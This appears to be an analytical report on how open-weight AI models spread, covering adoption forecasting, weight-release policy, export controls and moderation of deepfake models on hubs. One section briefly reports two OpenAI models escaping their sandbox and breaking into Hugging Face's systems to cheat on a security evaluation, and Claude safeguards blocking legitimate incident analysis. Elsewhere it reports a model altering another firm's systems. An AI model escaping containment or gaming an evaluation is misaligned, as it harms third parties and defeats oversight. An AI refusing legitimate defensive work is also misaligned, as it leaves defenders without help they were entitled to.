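The number of people using a new tool often follows an S-shape. It grows slowly at first, then quickly as users tell others, and levels off when most of the people who want it have it. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

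*N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))*

Here *N* is the number of users at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate and *t₀* is the moment when half the eventual users have arrived. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from plain exponential growth, whatever the ceiling. Two invented tools show the problem. Both start with 1,000 users and double about once a month at first, but one can reach a million people and the other ten million:

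| Month | Users, ceiling of 1 million | Users, ceiling of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 7,900 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 60,000 | 64,000 |
| 9 | 339,000 | 487,000 |
| 12 | 804,000 | 2.9 million |
| 18 | 996,000 | 9.6 million |

After six months, the two tools' user counts differ by about 6%, far less than the noise in any download count, although one tool will end up almost ten times as popular as the other. Their growth curves separate only when the less popular tool starts running out of new users. By then it already has a third of its eventual users, so a forecast is less useful.

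Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to forecast from early data anyway. They borrowed a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers and applied it to the number of fine-tunes of each base model:

*c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1*

The function Φ climbs from 0 to 1 over time, and μ and σ set when and how gradually. λ sets the ceiling of *c*, which approaches e^λ − 1. The formula reportedly fits most models reasonably well, but it failed on 10 of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, including several in the Llama 3 family.

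A curve that fits past months well also gives almost no information, evidently, about where growth will level off. For Llama 2 7B, the fitted λ is 17.2, which implies an eventual 30 million fine-tunes, but all of Hugging Face held only about 2.7 million public models in February 2026. For one of OpenAI's speech-recognition models, λ is about 295,000, and the implied ceiling is a number with about 128,000 digits.

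Bhandari and colleagues also applied the method to downloads. Using 20 days of data, they forecast that DeepSeek-R1 would pass 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 24.8 million by 23 May 2026, sixteen months after the release. The forecast, based on data from the weeks when R1 was in the news around the world, was more than 50 times too high.

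### Which early signs have researchers tested?

A useful early sign would be visible soon after a model's release and would distinguish later successes from failures when tested on models that weren't used to find it. No proposed sign has passed such a test.

Early downloads have come closest to predicting how fast a capability will spread. Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by the tenth-highest count for models of similar size at the same age. A score above 1 means the model is on pace with the ten most popular in its class. The metric compares models of similar size because small models get far more downloads. Lambert and Brand consider the ranking of recent models clear within as little as 30 days.

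The scores after one week are much less reliable. Five of the models that Lambert and Brand tracked had these scores after 7 and 90 days:

| Model | Score at 7 days | Score at 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek OCR | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| GLM-5 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6 | 9.6 |

Of these five, the model with the weakest first week finished first, and MiniMax M2.1 fell out of its top ten after a strong start. Some strong starts lasted. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, went from 19.2 after a week to 20.3 after 180 days. A model may also recover from a poor first few months. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout its monitoring period, yet by 23 May it was the fourth most downloaded model in the largest size class, with 16 million downloads. Lambert and Brand chose the models they tracked because they were notable, so the sample is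 small and not random.

Alibaba's Qwen's rising share of new fine-tunes and adapters was a real sign that it would overtake Meta's Llama, but it probably gave well under a year's notice, and this is a single case. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen first became the most popular base for new derivatives in June 2024, 15 months before it passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025. But they attribute most of the June 2024 spike to spam, and Llama led again in the second half of that year. The comparison also overstates the warning, because it sets a monthly share against a total built up since 2023, and a monthly figure will always turn first.

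Home use almost always requires a working conversion of the model, so a model without one is unlikely to spread among home users. A conversion is weaker evidence that a model will spread than it used to be, because a few volunteers now convert hundreds of models, including many that hardly anyone downloads. Fewer setup steps should also mean faster spread, because people drop out at each step, but nobody has compared step counts with later use across many projects. OpenClaw doesn't fit this pattern well, since its easiest version came out after interest had peaked.

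Hosted prices are public and change quickly, which makes them an attractive predictor of how fast a capability will spread, but they may follow demand as well as drive it. DeepSeek's models are cheap, and in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Its requests had grown 12.6-fold since the previous September, against threefold for Google. Less than two weeks later, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. One would need to compare many launches to separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

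Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of what popular models have in common, *Learning From the Best*. They described 66,909 Hugging Face models with 31 features and trained a program to separate the top 10% by downloads from the bottom 80%. Given one model from each group, the program ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Popular models were more likely to have long descriptions, code examples and links to papers.

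This does not show that a long description is an early sign of popularity. Wu and colleagues included only models at least six months old and recorded the features at the same time as the downloads. A long description may therefore have come after the downloads, since developers have good reason to improve a popular model's page. Leaving out the middle 10% also made the task easier. When they trained the program on one kind of model or developer and tested it on another, its score dropped by 0.12 to 0.17 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

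Their sample is most useful for showing how rarely models spread. Of the 967,002 models that were old enough and large enough to be real uploads, only 6.9% had received at least two likes. Bhandari and colleagues found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. A forecaster who predicted that every new upload would fail to spread would nearly always be right, so an early sign is useful only if it predicts better than that.

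Llama 3's reception was a very poor guide to Llama 4's, even though Meta had an established brand and a large base of users when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Llama family's share of the open-model text processed through OpenRouter fell from 37.4% that January to zero by August. The data cover only each month's ten leading models, so "zero" means that Llama had dropped off the list. Llama held up better on other measures and remained the base for about a tenth of new derivatives.

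A model can also be popular on one measure and obscure on another. Within about a month of its release, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash accounted for 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model text, with no matching rise in Hugging Face downloads. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work despite the attention it got. This is surely too strong, since R1 and its sister model V3 handled up to 75.6% of OpenRouter's open-model text in June 2025, though the figures do not show what people used the models for.

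### Casual and skilled users

Early data can mislead forecasters partly because the people who use a model in its first weeks are unusually technical. They can compile a program, fix a broken file and manage without an installer. There are few of them, so their adoption curve rises fast and flattens early. Casual users arrive once somebody removes the setup steps or hosts the model. Total adoption is the sum of these two S-curves, and the second may not have begun when a forecaster looks at the first.

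Suppose 20,000 skilled people take up a tool within three months and growth levels off. A curve fitted at month three would put the ceiling at about 20,000 users. If an easy app then appears that two million others would use, that estimate is about a hundredth of the true figure. OpenClaw's quiet first two months could have misled a forecaster in the same way. A forecaster could also make the opposite mistake by assuming that an easier app will bring many new users to a tool that only skilled people want.

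No one publishes separate counts for the two groups, but a forecaster can still use the distinction to decide which lag matters. For a task that needs skill anyway, such as breaking into a company's network, the important date is the release of capable weights, because packaging adds little. The arrival of a good hosted service matters more for things many people would do if they were easy, such as making sexual deepfakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats closed models' lead of about six months as time to prepare for dangerous open models. That is roughly all the warning the public would have before skilled attackers could use them, though unskilled attackers may take longer to follow.

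Capable models are starting to blur this line because they supply some of the skill. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an expert can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases and produced working attacks for about $1,000 each. Epoch's researchers knew what to ask for and how to check the result, so the experiment does not show that a beginner could do the same. But it does suggest that, for some attacks, the price of computation is becoming as useful as the number of experts for predicting who can carry them out.

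## Rules on releasing weights

Forecasts of how widely people will use a model can be wrong by a factor of 50. A closed developer can respond to a wrong forecast by changing or withdrawing the model, but a developer that publishes weights cannot recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which people were downloading over three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but people could have kept using and sharing the copies they already had.

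Almost everything hobbyists contribute, including conversions, installers, fine-tunes and many of the hosted services, comes after a developer releases a model's weights. People who have the weights can also undo the safeguards the developer trained into the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button", so after publication no single party controls what happens to the model.

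### Testing a model that will keep improving

A laboratory normally tests the model it is about to publish, but within months users may have a better one. Four months after LLaMA's release, a hobbyist quadrupled the length of text it could handle. OpenClaw gave existing models access to people's email and files. Casper and colleagues point out that a little extra training and more time to reason can lift a model well above its developer's advertised scores. They also cite an experiment in which a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer. A test without documents or search tools would not have revealed this.

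Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will not publish a model that can complete more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its new model completes 30%. If a good fine-tune would add 10 points, a longer context 5 and better tools 15, the model could reach 60% without any change to the original file. Adding the gains is only a rough guide, because they might overlap or reinforce one another. The developer would do better to make the improvements itself and test the result. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss, fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes before release to see how capable it became.

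Developers cannot test a model with tools that do not exist yet, so they also need to leave a margin below their limit. The margin has to cover years of later improvements, since people were still making adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost three years after its release. Quantization, by contrast, makes a model slightly worse.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open weights, sorted by stage of a model's life:

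| Stage | Problems | What researchers do not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | 3 | Which dangerous abilities disappear when a developer leaves the relevant data out; how to filter huge collections in many languages; whether a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless data |
| Training the model to resist harmful changes | 3 | How to make it forget a subject for good; how to change particular beliefs without side effects; how to stop it using harmful material that a user supplies |
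| Testing modified versions | 4 | How to standardise the tests; which modifications give the worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Whether users could reconstruct parts of a model that the developer keeps on a server; how to make such a split model fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption could restrict its use |
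| Tracing models afterwards | 3 | How to mark a model so that the mark survives changes; how to work out which models it came from; how to prove how its developer trained it |

Filtering the training data looks the most promising. Leaving out a whole field of science seems to last better than teaching a model to refuse. One team's filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Another team found that its version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering is also a poor fit for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. For image generators, it probably restrains hobbyists very little, because an adapter trained on 20 pictures can supply a style or subject that the developer left out. Restoring a scientific field would take far more material.

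Hobbyists' ordinary work can make models harder to trace. Quantization, fine-tuning and merging can each make a model's hidden mark undetectable, so a volunteer who converts a file for laptops may erase the mark without knowing it was there. The methods for working out a model's ancestry cannot yet handle merged models, and checking all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Encryption is even further from practical use, since current methods are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, and the smallest LLaMA has seven billion.

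Casper and colleagues also checked what developers report. Of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, six came with at least a sentence about filtering or choosing data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with tests of harmful modification. None of the developers mentioned training for resistance, staged release or tracing. Of six image and video models, including several that people commonly use for deepfakes, two came with only a brief mention of safe data. Developers may do more than they report, but people outside the company can't check or build on unreported work.

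### Kimi K3 and the dispute in Washington

In June 2026 the US government abruptly restricted access to two closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later lifted the restrictions.

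On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, K3 came third on the Intelligence Index, though Moonshot said the model trailed the strongest closed models. At four bits per weight, K3 would take up about 1.4 TB, so hobbyists would not run it at home.

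On 20 July Axios reported that some officials wanted to revive earlier plans to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. Two articles that retell the Axios report, ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) and, in more detail, 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026), describe these options:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would stop Americans from using their technology without a government licence.
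- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish warnings about Chinese laboratories.
- The president could order companies that use Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for leaked data.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains. It had circulated a draft rule in the summer of 2025, but officials who feared that it would stifle innovation stopped it.

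Each of these options applies to the people who use the models and leaves the files available. They would most affect companies with lawyers and government customers, and would hardly affect someone running a model on a graphics card at home.

On 23 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips in breach of US export controls. The technical case was in dispute from the start. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think distillation could explain K3's performance, and notes that the researcher Nathan Lambert also considers its effect overstated. Even if the charge was true, it concerned theft, which does not determine whether a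 model is dangerous.

The industry replied the next day with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories at first, not including OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI soon joined, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists 32. By August there were over a hundred. The signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and help defenders keep up with attackers. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but thought a ban was the wrong response. Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips used to run models.

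Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never asked for a ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, and limits on chip exports and distillation. Astral Codex Ten found the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei did not say what should happen then.

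By 28 July SiliconANGLE was describing K3 as the largest open-weight model in the world. The administration did not impose a ban, though it does not seem to have announced a decision against one. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. It had turned to narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases and support for American open models, while Anthropic changed its own service to make distillation harder. In November, Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

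### China's draft export controls

Beijing could do more than Washington to stop Chinese weights from spreading, because it can act before a company publishes them. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting overseas access to the country's best models. On 16 October the government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. The restricted group could include models with two trillion or more parameters and models with certain world-leading abilities, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters.

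The draft is much milder towards open weights than the headlines suggested. The table combines the PBS News report with two accounts of the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) and 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026):

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Exports the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data | Banned |
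| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Installs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Can get an automatic licence, more or less on filing |
| Offers a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other programs) | Outside the controls |
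| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

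A limit of two trillion parameters would hardly affect hobbyists directly, because they cannot run models that large at home. It is also a crude measure of danger, since GLM 5.2 is far below the limit and people have already used it for serious security work. The licence may matter more than the threshold, because a state that approves every filing today can stop approving them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the draft as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so hobbyists everywhere would notice a cutoff within months.

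### Restricting releases above a danger threshold

The best argument for a threshold is that releasing weights is irreversible. If governments wait for clear evidence that a model is dangerous, the evidence will arrive after the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that a developer may learn that it has crossed a dangerous line only after publishing. A rule applied before publication has to bind only one company, rather than everyone with a copy.

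If the developer obeys and the weights do not leak, as LLaMA's did, hobbyists have nothing to convert. But other developers will reach the same ability. Suppose three companies willing to publish their weights would reach it after four, six and nine months. A rule that binds only the first delays open weights by two months, and one that binds the first two delays them by five. The delay from a national threshold therefore depends on how close behind other developers are. Five months might be enough to fix many of the flaws that the model could find in common software. It would do very little about fake photographs, because older models are already good enough to make them.

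Banning weights that are already public is harder. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American users while bad actors abroad downloaded the files anyway. Members of r/LocalLLaMA say much the same. MacCarthy replies that gun laws and copyright laws also fail to stop everyone, and that most people get models through hubs and cloud companies that American law can reach. The comparison with guns is weak because copying a file is free. Copyright is a closer comparison, but plenty of piracy persists despite it. Still, MacCarthy is right that a ban would affect most users. Many people gave up on local models because installation was awkward, and having to find the files on an obscure site would put off many more.

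Such a ban would work much better on large models than on small ones. Running K3 takes several servers, which people usually rent from companies that a government can instruct. Qwen3.8 27B fits on one graphics card, so people can run it without anyone's permission. The advantage of restricting large models fades, because models that fit on a home card tend to match the best closed models of about a year earlier. Bans also put a country's own researchers at a disadvantage. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out that researchers in every other country could keep using the banned models while Americans could not.

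### Requiring a risk review

MacCarthy objects that the US government's voluntary safety review of powerful models apparently leaves out those with open weights, though he does not want to ban open weights in general. He gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta. Because of a testing company's mistake, it got onto the internet during a security test and altered another firm's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing 1.1 but exempting 1.2 because of a business decision about the weights.

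The usual objection is that a review examines a model with its safeguards in place, while bad actors will use one without them. MacCarthy correctly answers that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too, but a closed developer can notice the abuse and respond. A better answer is for reviewers to test the most capable version that a determined user could make, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, so that the result does not depend on safeguards that may not last. For anyone who wants a review, the third group of Casper's problems, testing modified versions, is therefore the most urgent, because there is no standard way to do it yet.

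A review doesn't affect hobbyists' access to a model that passes. If a model fails, the review is effective only if the developer must then withhold the weights, as MacCarthy acknowledges. He would make passing a condition of access to the American market, which gives foreign companies a reason to comply. But a company that earns nothing in America could still publish its weights without passing.

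The review would also have to exempt hobbyists. No agency could examine every model on Hugging Face, but a few hundred account for most downloads, so reviewing the original releases would cover most use. It would miss the rare fine-tune that someone built to cause harm, but that person would not have submitted it for review anyway.

### Graded release

A developer can also release a model in stages, checking for problems at each one. It might start with a small group of testers, then offer a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune the model on its own computers, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. This approach is attractive because the developer can reverse every stage except publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose similar tiers, allowing more openness when developers can show that a model's risks are manageable.

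Of the four approaches, graded release gives the developer the most information for the least restriction. A period of hosted fine-tuning is especially useful. Casper and colleagues note that people who want a harmful version have little reason to hide their training data if the developer isn't blocking anything, so the developer can see what they attempt. K3 had a short graded release, with eleven days between the announcement and the promised date for the weights. That was long enough for testers to rank the model but probably too short for anyone to build much on it.

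A staged release has to start with hosted access, though, which keeps the weights in one place. Giving them to selected people is almost as irreversible as publishing them, because any recipient can share them. Meta limited its first LLaMA release to approved researchers, and the restriction lasted about a week. During hosted access, fewer people use the model at home, and some users may move to a rival that has already published its weights. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to hurry, and none of the ten language models in Casper's survey came with a report of a staged release.

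### No limits and faster defence

An incident in July 2026 supports the case against restricting weight releases. Two OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a security evaluation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with Claude models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work as if it were an attack. It then ran a quantized copy of GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which kept sensitive data inside the company, and went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the episode to argue that strict safeguards in closed models can weaken security. The models that broke in were also closed, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack.

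One incident does not show how often defenders need open weights. Closed developers could have solved Hugging Face's problem by giving trusted security teams a less restricted model, and Uren says Anthropic and OpenAI already run such programmes for leading security firms. Smaller organisations are less likely to be admitted, and they would also be the ones relying on volunteers' conversions and installers.

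Astral Codex Ten argues for waiting on different grounds. Its author expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually but thinks governments will act soon after the first serious harm, so campaigning for a ban now would waste political influence. On this view, hacking would cause expensive damage before it caused a collapse, and AI should make bioterrorists, who have mostly been incompetent, slightly more dangerous before it makes them much more dangerous. The argument's main weakness, which its author acknowledges, is that AI may improve so fast that no small attack comes first. Another is that a ban after the first disaster would stop later releases but leave the model that caused it on thousands of disks, and hobbyists would go on making it easier to use.

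Without limits, weights circulate freely and nobody is deterred from using them, so the outcome depends on whether defenders gain as much as attackers. In hacking, defenders might, because both sides can search the same code for flaws. With sexual deepfakes, they don't, because a woman whose classmate has made fake pictures of her gains nothing from running the same image generator. Governments were also slow to respond to deepfakes. The United States passed its takedown law more than seven years after the first videos appeared.

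## Rules for hubs, tools and hosted services

Payment companies acted on deepfakes faster than governments did. In the spring of 2025 they helped push Civitai into banning tens of thousands of models within about a month, without a court order. Rules can also apply to tool makers, hosted services and individual users.

### Civitai and its payment firms

Civitai already banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed adapters that could make them. On 23 April 2025 it tightened its rules under pressure from payment firms. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people from earning money with the likenesses of real people, and made such content harder to find.

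This did not satisfy the payment firms. In May Civitai lost its card processor, and on 22 May it announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. The company wrote in *Policy Update* (2025) that it had to do so within the week to continue talks with specialist payment firms. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act three days before the announcement, but the Act gave platforms a year to prepare, so pressure from the payment firms probably explains the hurry.

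Hawkins and colleagues noted in an update to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) that the ban applied to all of the nearly 35,000 models they had counted. The ban also covered pictures suitable for any audience, so users lost fan art of actors, caricatures of politicians and adapters they had trained on their own faces.

Payment firms are powerful because a few of them handle most card payments, and a site that loses them cannot easily replace them. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, where many of Civitai's makers had moved their models, "temporarily" restricted pornography and celebrity likenesses for the same reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Civitai later got card payments back through the payment company Stripe. It credits its moderation system, which let the firms' compliance staff see how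 much control it had over its content. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, good moderation can help a site regain card payments.

### Judging a file by what it might produce

Civitai's rule is crude, but a more precise one is hard to write. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale explain that a hub could judge a model by its maker's intent, by how people have used it or by what it could do. They compare these standards to the legal tests of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

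A model's intended use is the easiest to check because a moderator can read its page, but makers can lie or use coded language. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 66 image models whose names disguised banned words, for example by replacing letters with digits. Actual use is harder to check because it mostly happens on people's own computers. And if hubs banned every model that could make a sexual picture of a real person, they would have to remove nearly every good image generator.

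Adapters make moderation harder because people can combine them. One adapter may reproduce an actress's face and another may add nudity to any picture. Together they can make a nude deepfake of her, though neither can alone. Banning all adapters of real people spares moderators from guessing how someone will combine them.

In 2022, Hugging Face hosted a language model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The YouTuber also let the model post on the board over 30,000 times. The company's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if its maker added warnings and switched off the page's demo. Staff then blocked the model entirely because they could not find a licence or access rule that would limit it to research.

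The wording of a licence can also decide whether a hub removes a model. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing, on the grounds that the underlying software's licence forbade political activity. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat such a model as lawful satire.

Hubs often restrict a model instead of removing it, for example by hiding it from search, switching off its demo or requiring an account to download it. GitHub put the faceswap project behind a login in 2018 and seems to have dropped the requirement the next year. Gorwa and Veale doubt that such measures do much when nobody checks account holders' identities, and call some of them "friction theatre". The term seems too harsh in the case of casual users, some of whom will give up at a login page, but anyone planning to misuse a model can open an account in a minute.

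### Where the removed models went

Civitai's users expected the ban and organised on Discord to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The uploaded models probably accounted for more than a seventh of actual use, because people tend to save popular files first. Other users will have kept private copies.

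Wang and colleagues studied eight hubs up to May 2026 and found 23,947 image models, counting copies separately, whose pages advertised something that at least one of the hubs restricts. Only 935 were for depicting real people. Most were for sexual content in general, and many copied characters owned by others, so the figures describe the spread of restricted models more than the spread of deepfakes.

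CivArchive, a site that indexes models from other hubs and publishes no content policy, held 8,318 of them. Civitai had deleted 997 of these, but people could still get them through CivArchive. The largest jump came on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first round of new rules and a month before it banned content depicting real people.

This looks more like an archive saving files in a hurry than makers leaving Civitai. Every CivArchive model in Wang and colleagues' study was a copy from another site, and the number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. They nevertheless call this a migration and suggest that the rules influenced developers' choice of platform.

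CivArchive depends on larger companies, though. It mostly links to files hosted elsewhere, and it keeps its saved copies mainly on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to just 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, so this helps the repositories escape notice.

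So one company could remove many of the copies if it looked for them. Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share fingerprints of the models they ban. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and identical files always have the same one. Hubs could use fingerprints to catch exact copies, which most archived files probably are. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this method would not stop a determined uploader.

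Few laws require hubs to do any of this. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023. Moderation remains patchy even on hubs that try. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched several hubs for coded terms for sexual deepfakes and found many matching models, especially on Civitai. A matching term does not prove what a model is for, so this is only rough evidence of patchy moderation.

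### Volunteer maintainers and the one-third rule

The people who write tools such as ComfyUI and llama.cpp control the default settings and safety features, but not what users do. Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, argues on dri.es that developers and users should each be responsible for what they control. The Drupal project is not to blame when someone runs a fraudulent website on its software, but it is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws. He compares AI to cars, whose manufacturers must meet safety standards and whose drivers must pass a test.

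This is sensible for most tools, because very few exist to cause harm. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that referred to at least one of the models in their study. They identified only 15 as built for a harmful service, though 240 had too little documentation to classify. The largest group was workflow tools like ComfyUI, with 267 projects.

Maintainers could add filters, but users can remove them. Hugging Face's image software has an optional filter for harmful pictures. Of the 1,141 complete models in the study, 45 came with it, and eight of those models' pages explained how to switch it off. A filter that is on by default is still worth having because it affects people who never change the settings, but it won't stop anyone who looks for instructions.

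The EU's AI Act regulates volunteers fairly lightly. It generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under its transparency rules or do something the Act prohibits. Developers of open-source general-purpose models are also exempt from most documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. This exemption is narrower for the most powerful models. Gorwa and Veale found it unclear when uploading a model for a particular purpose counts as putting it into service, which would matter to hobbyists who publish specialised fine-tunes.

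A hobbyist who changes somebody else's model could in principle become a developer under the Act. Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 set a rough limit of a third of the computation used to train the original model. Someone who uses more than that to modify a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties, but only for the modification. If the modifier cannot find or estimate that figure for the original model, the limit is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful kind.

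Hobbyists are nowhere near this limit. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Training a model of 27 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would be about 5.4 × 10²³. A hobbyist who fine-tunes that model on 10 million tokens uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/300,000 of the limit. A gaming card that performs 30 trillion operations a second would need nearly 600 years to reach it. Merging two models takes almost no computation, so it falls even further below the limit.

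The rule therefore protects hobbyists from paperwork meant for companies, but computation is a poor measure of harm. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that making an adapter of a real person takes 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a home computer. The EU would have to use other rules to stop people from making and distributing such adapters.

### Bans on nudification services

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), they forbid selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Systems already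 on the market must comply too.

The ban covers more than sites that advertise nudification. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. A general chatbot that edits photos, like Grok, would have to meet this standard.

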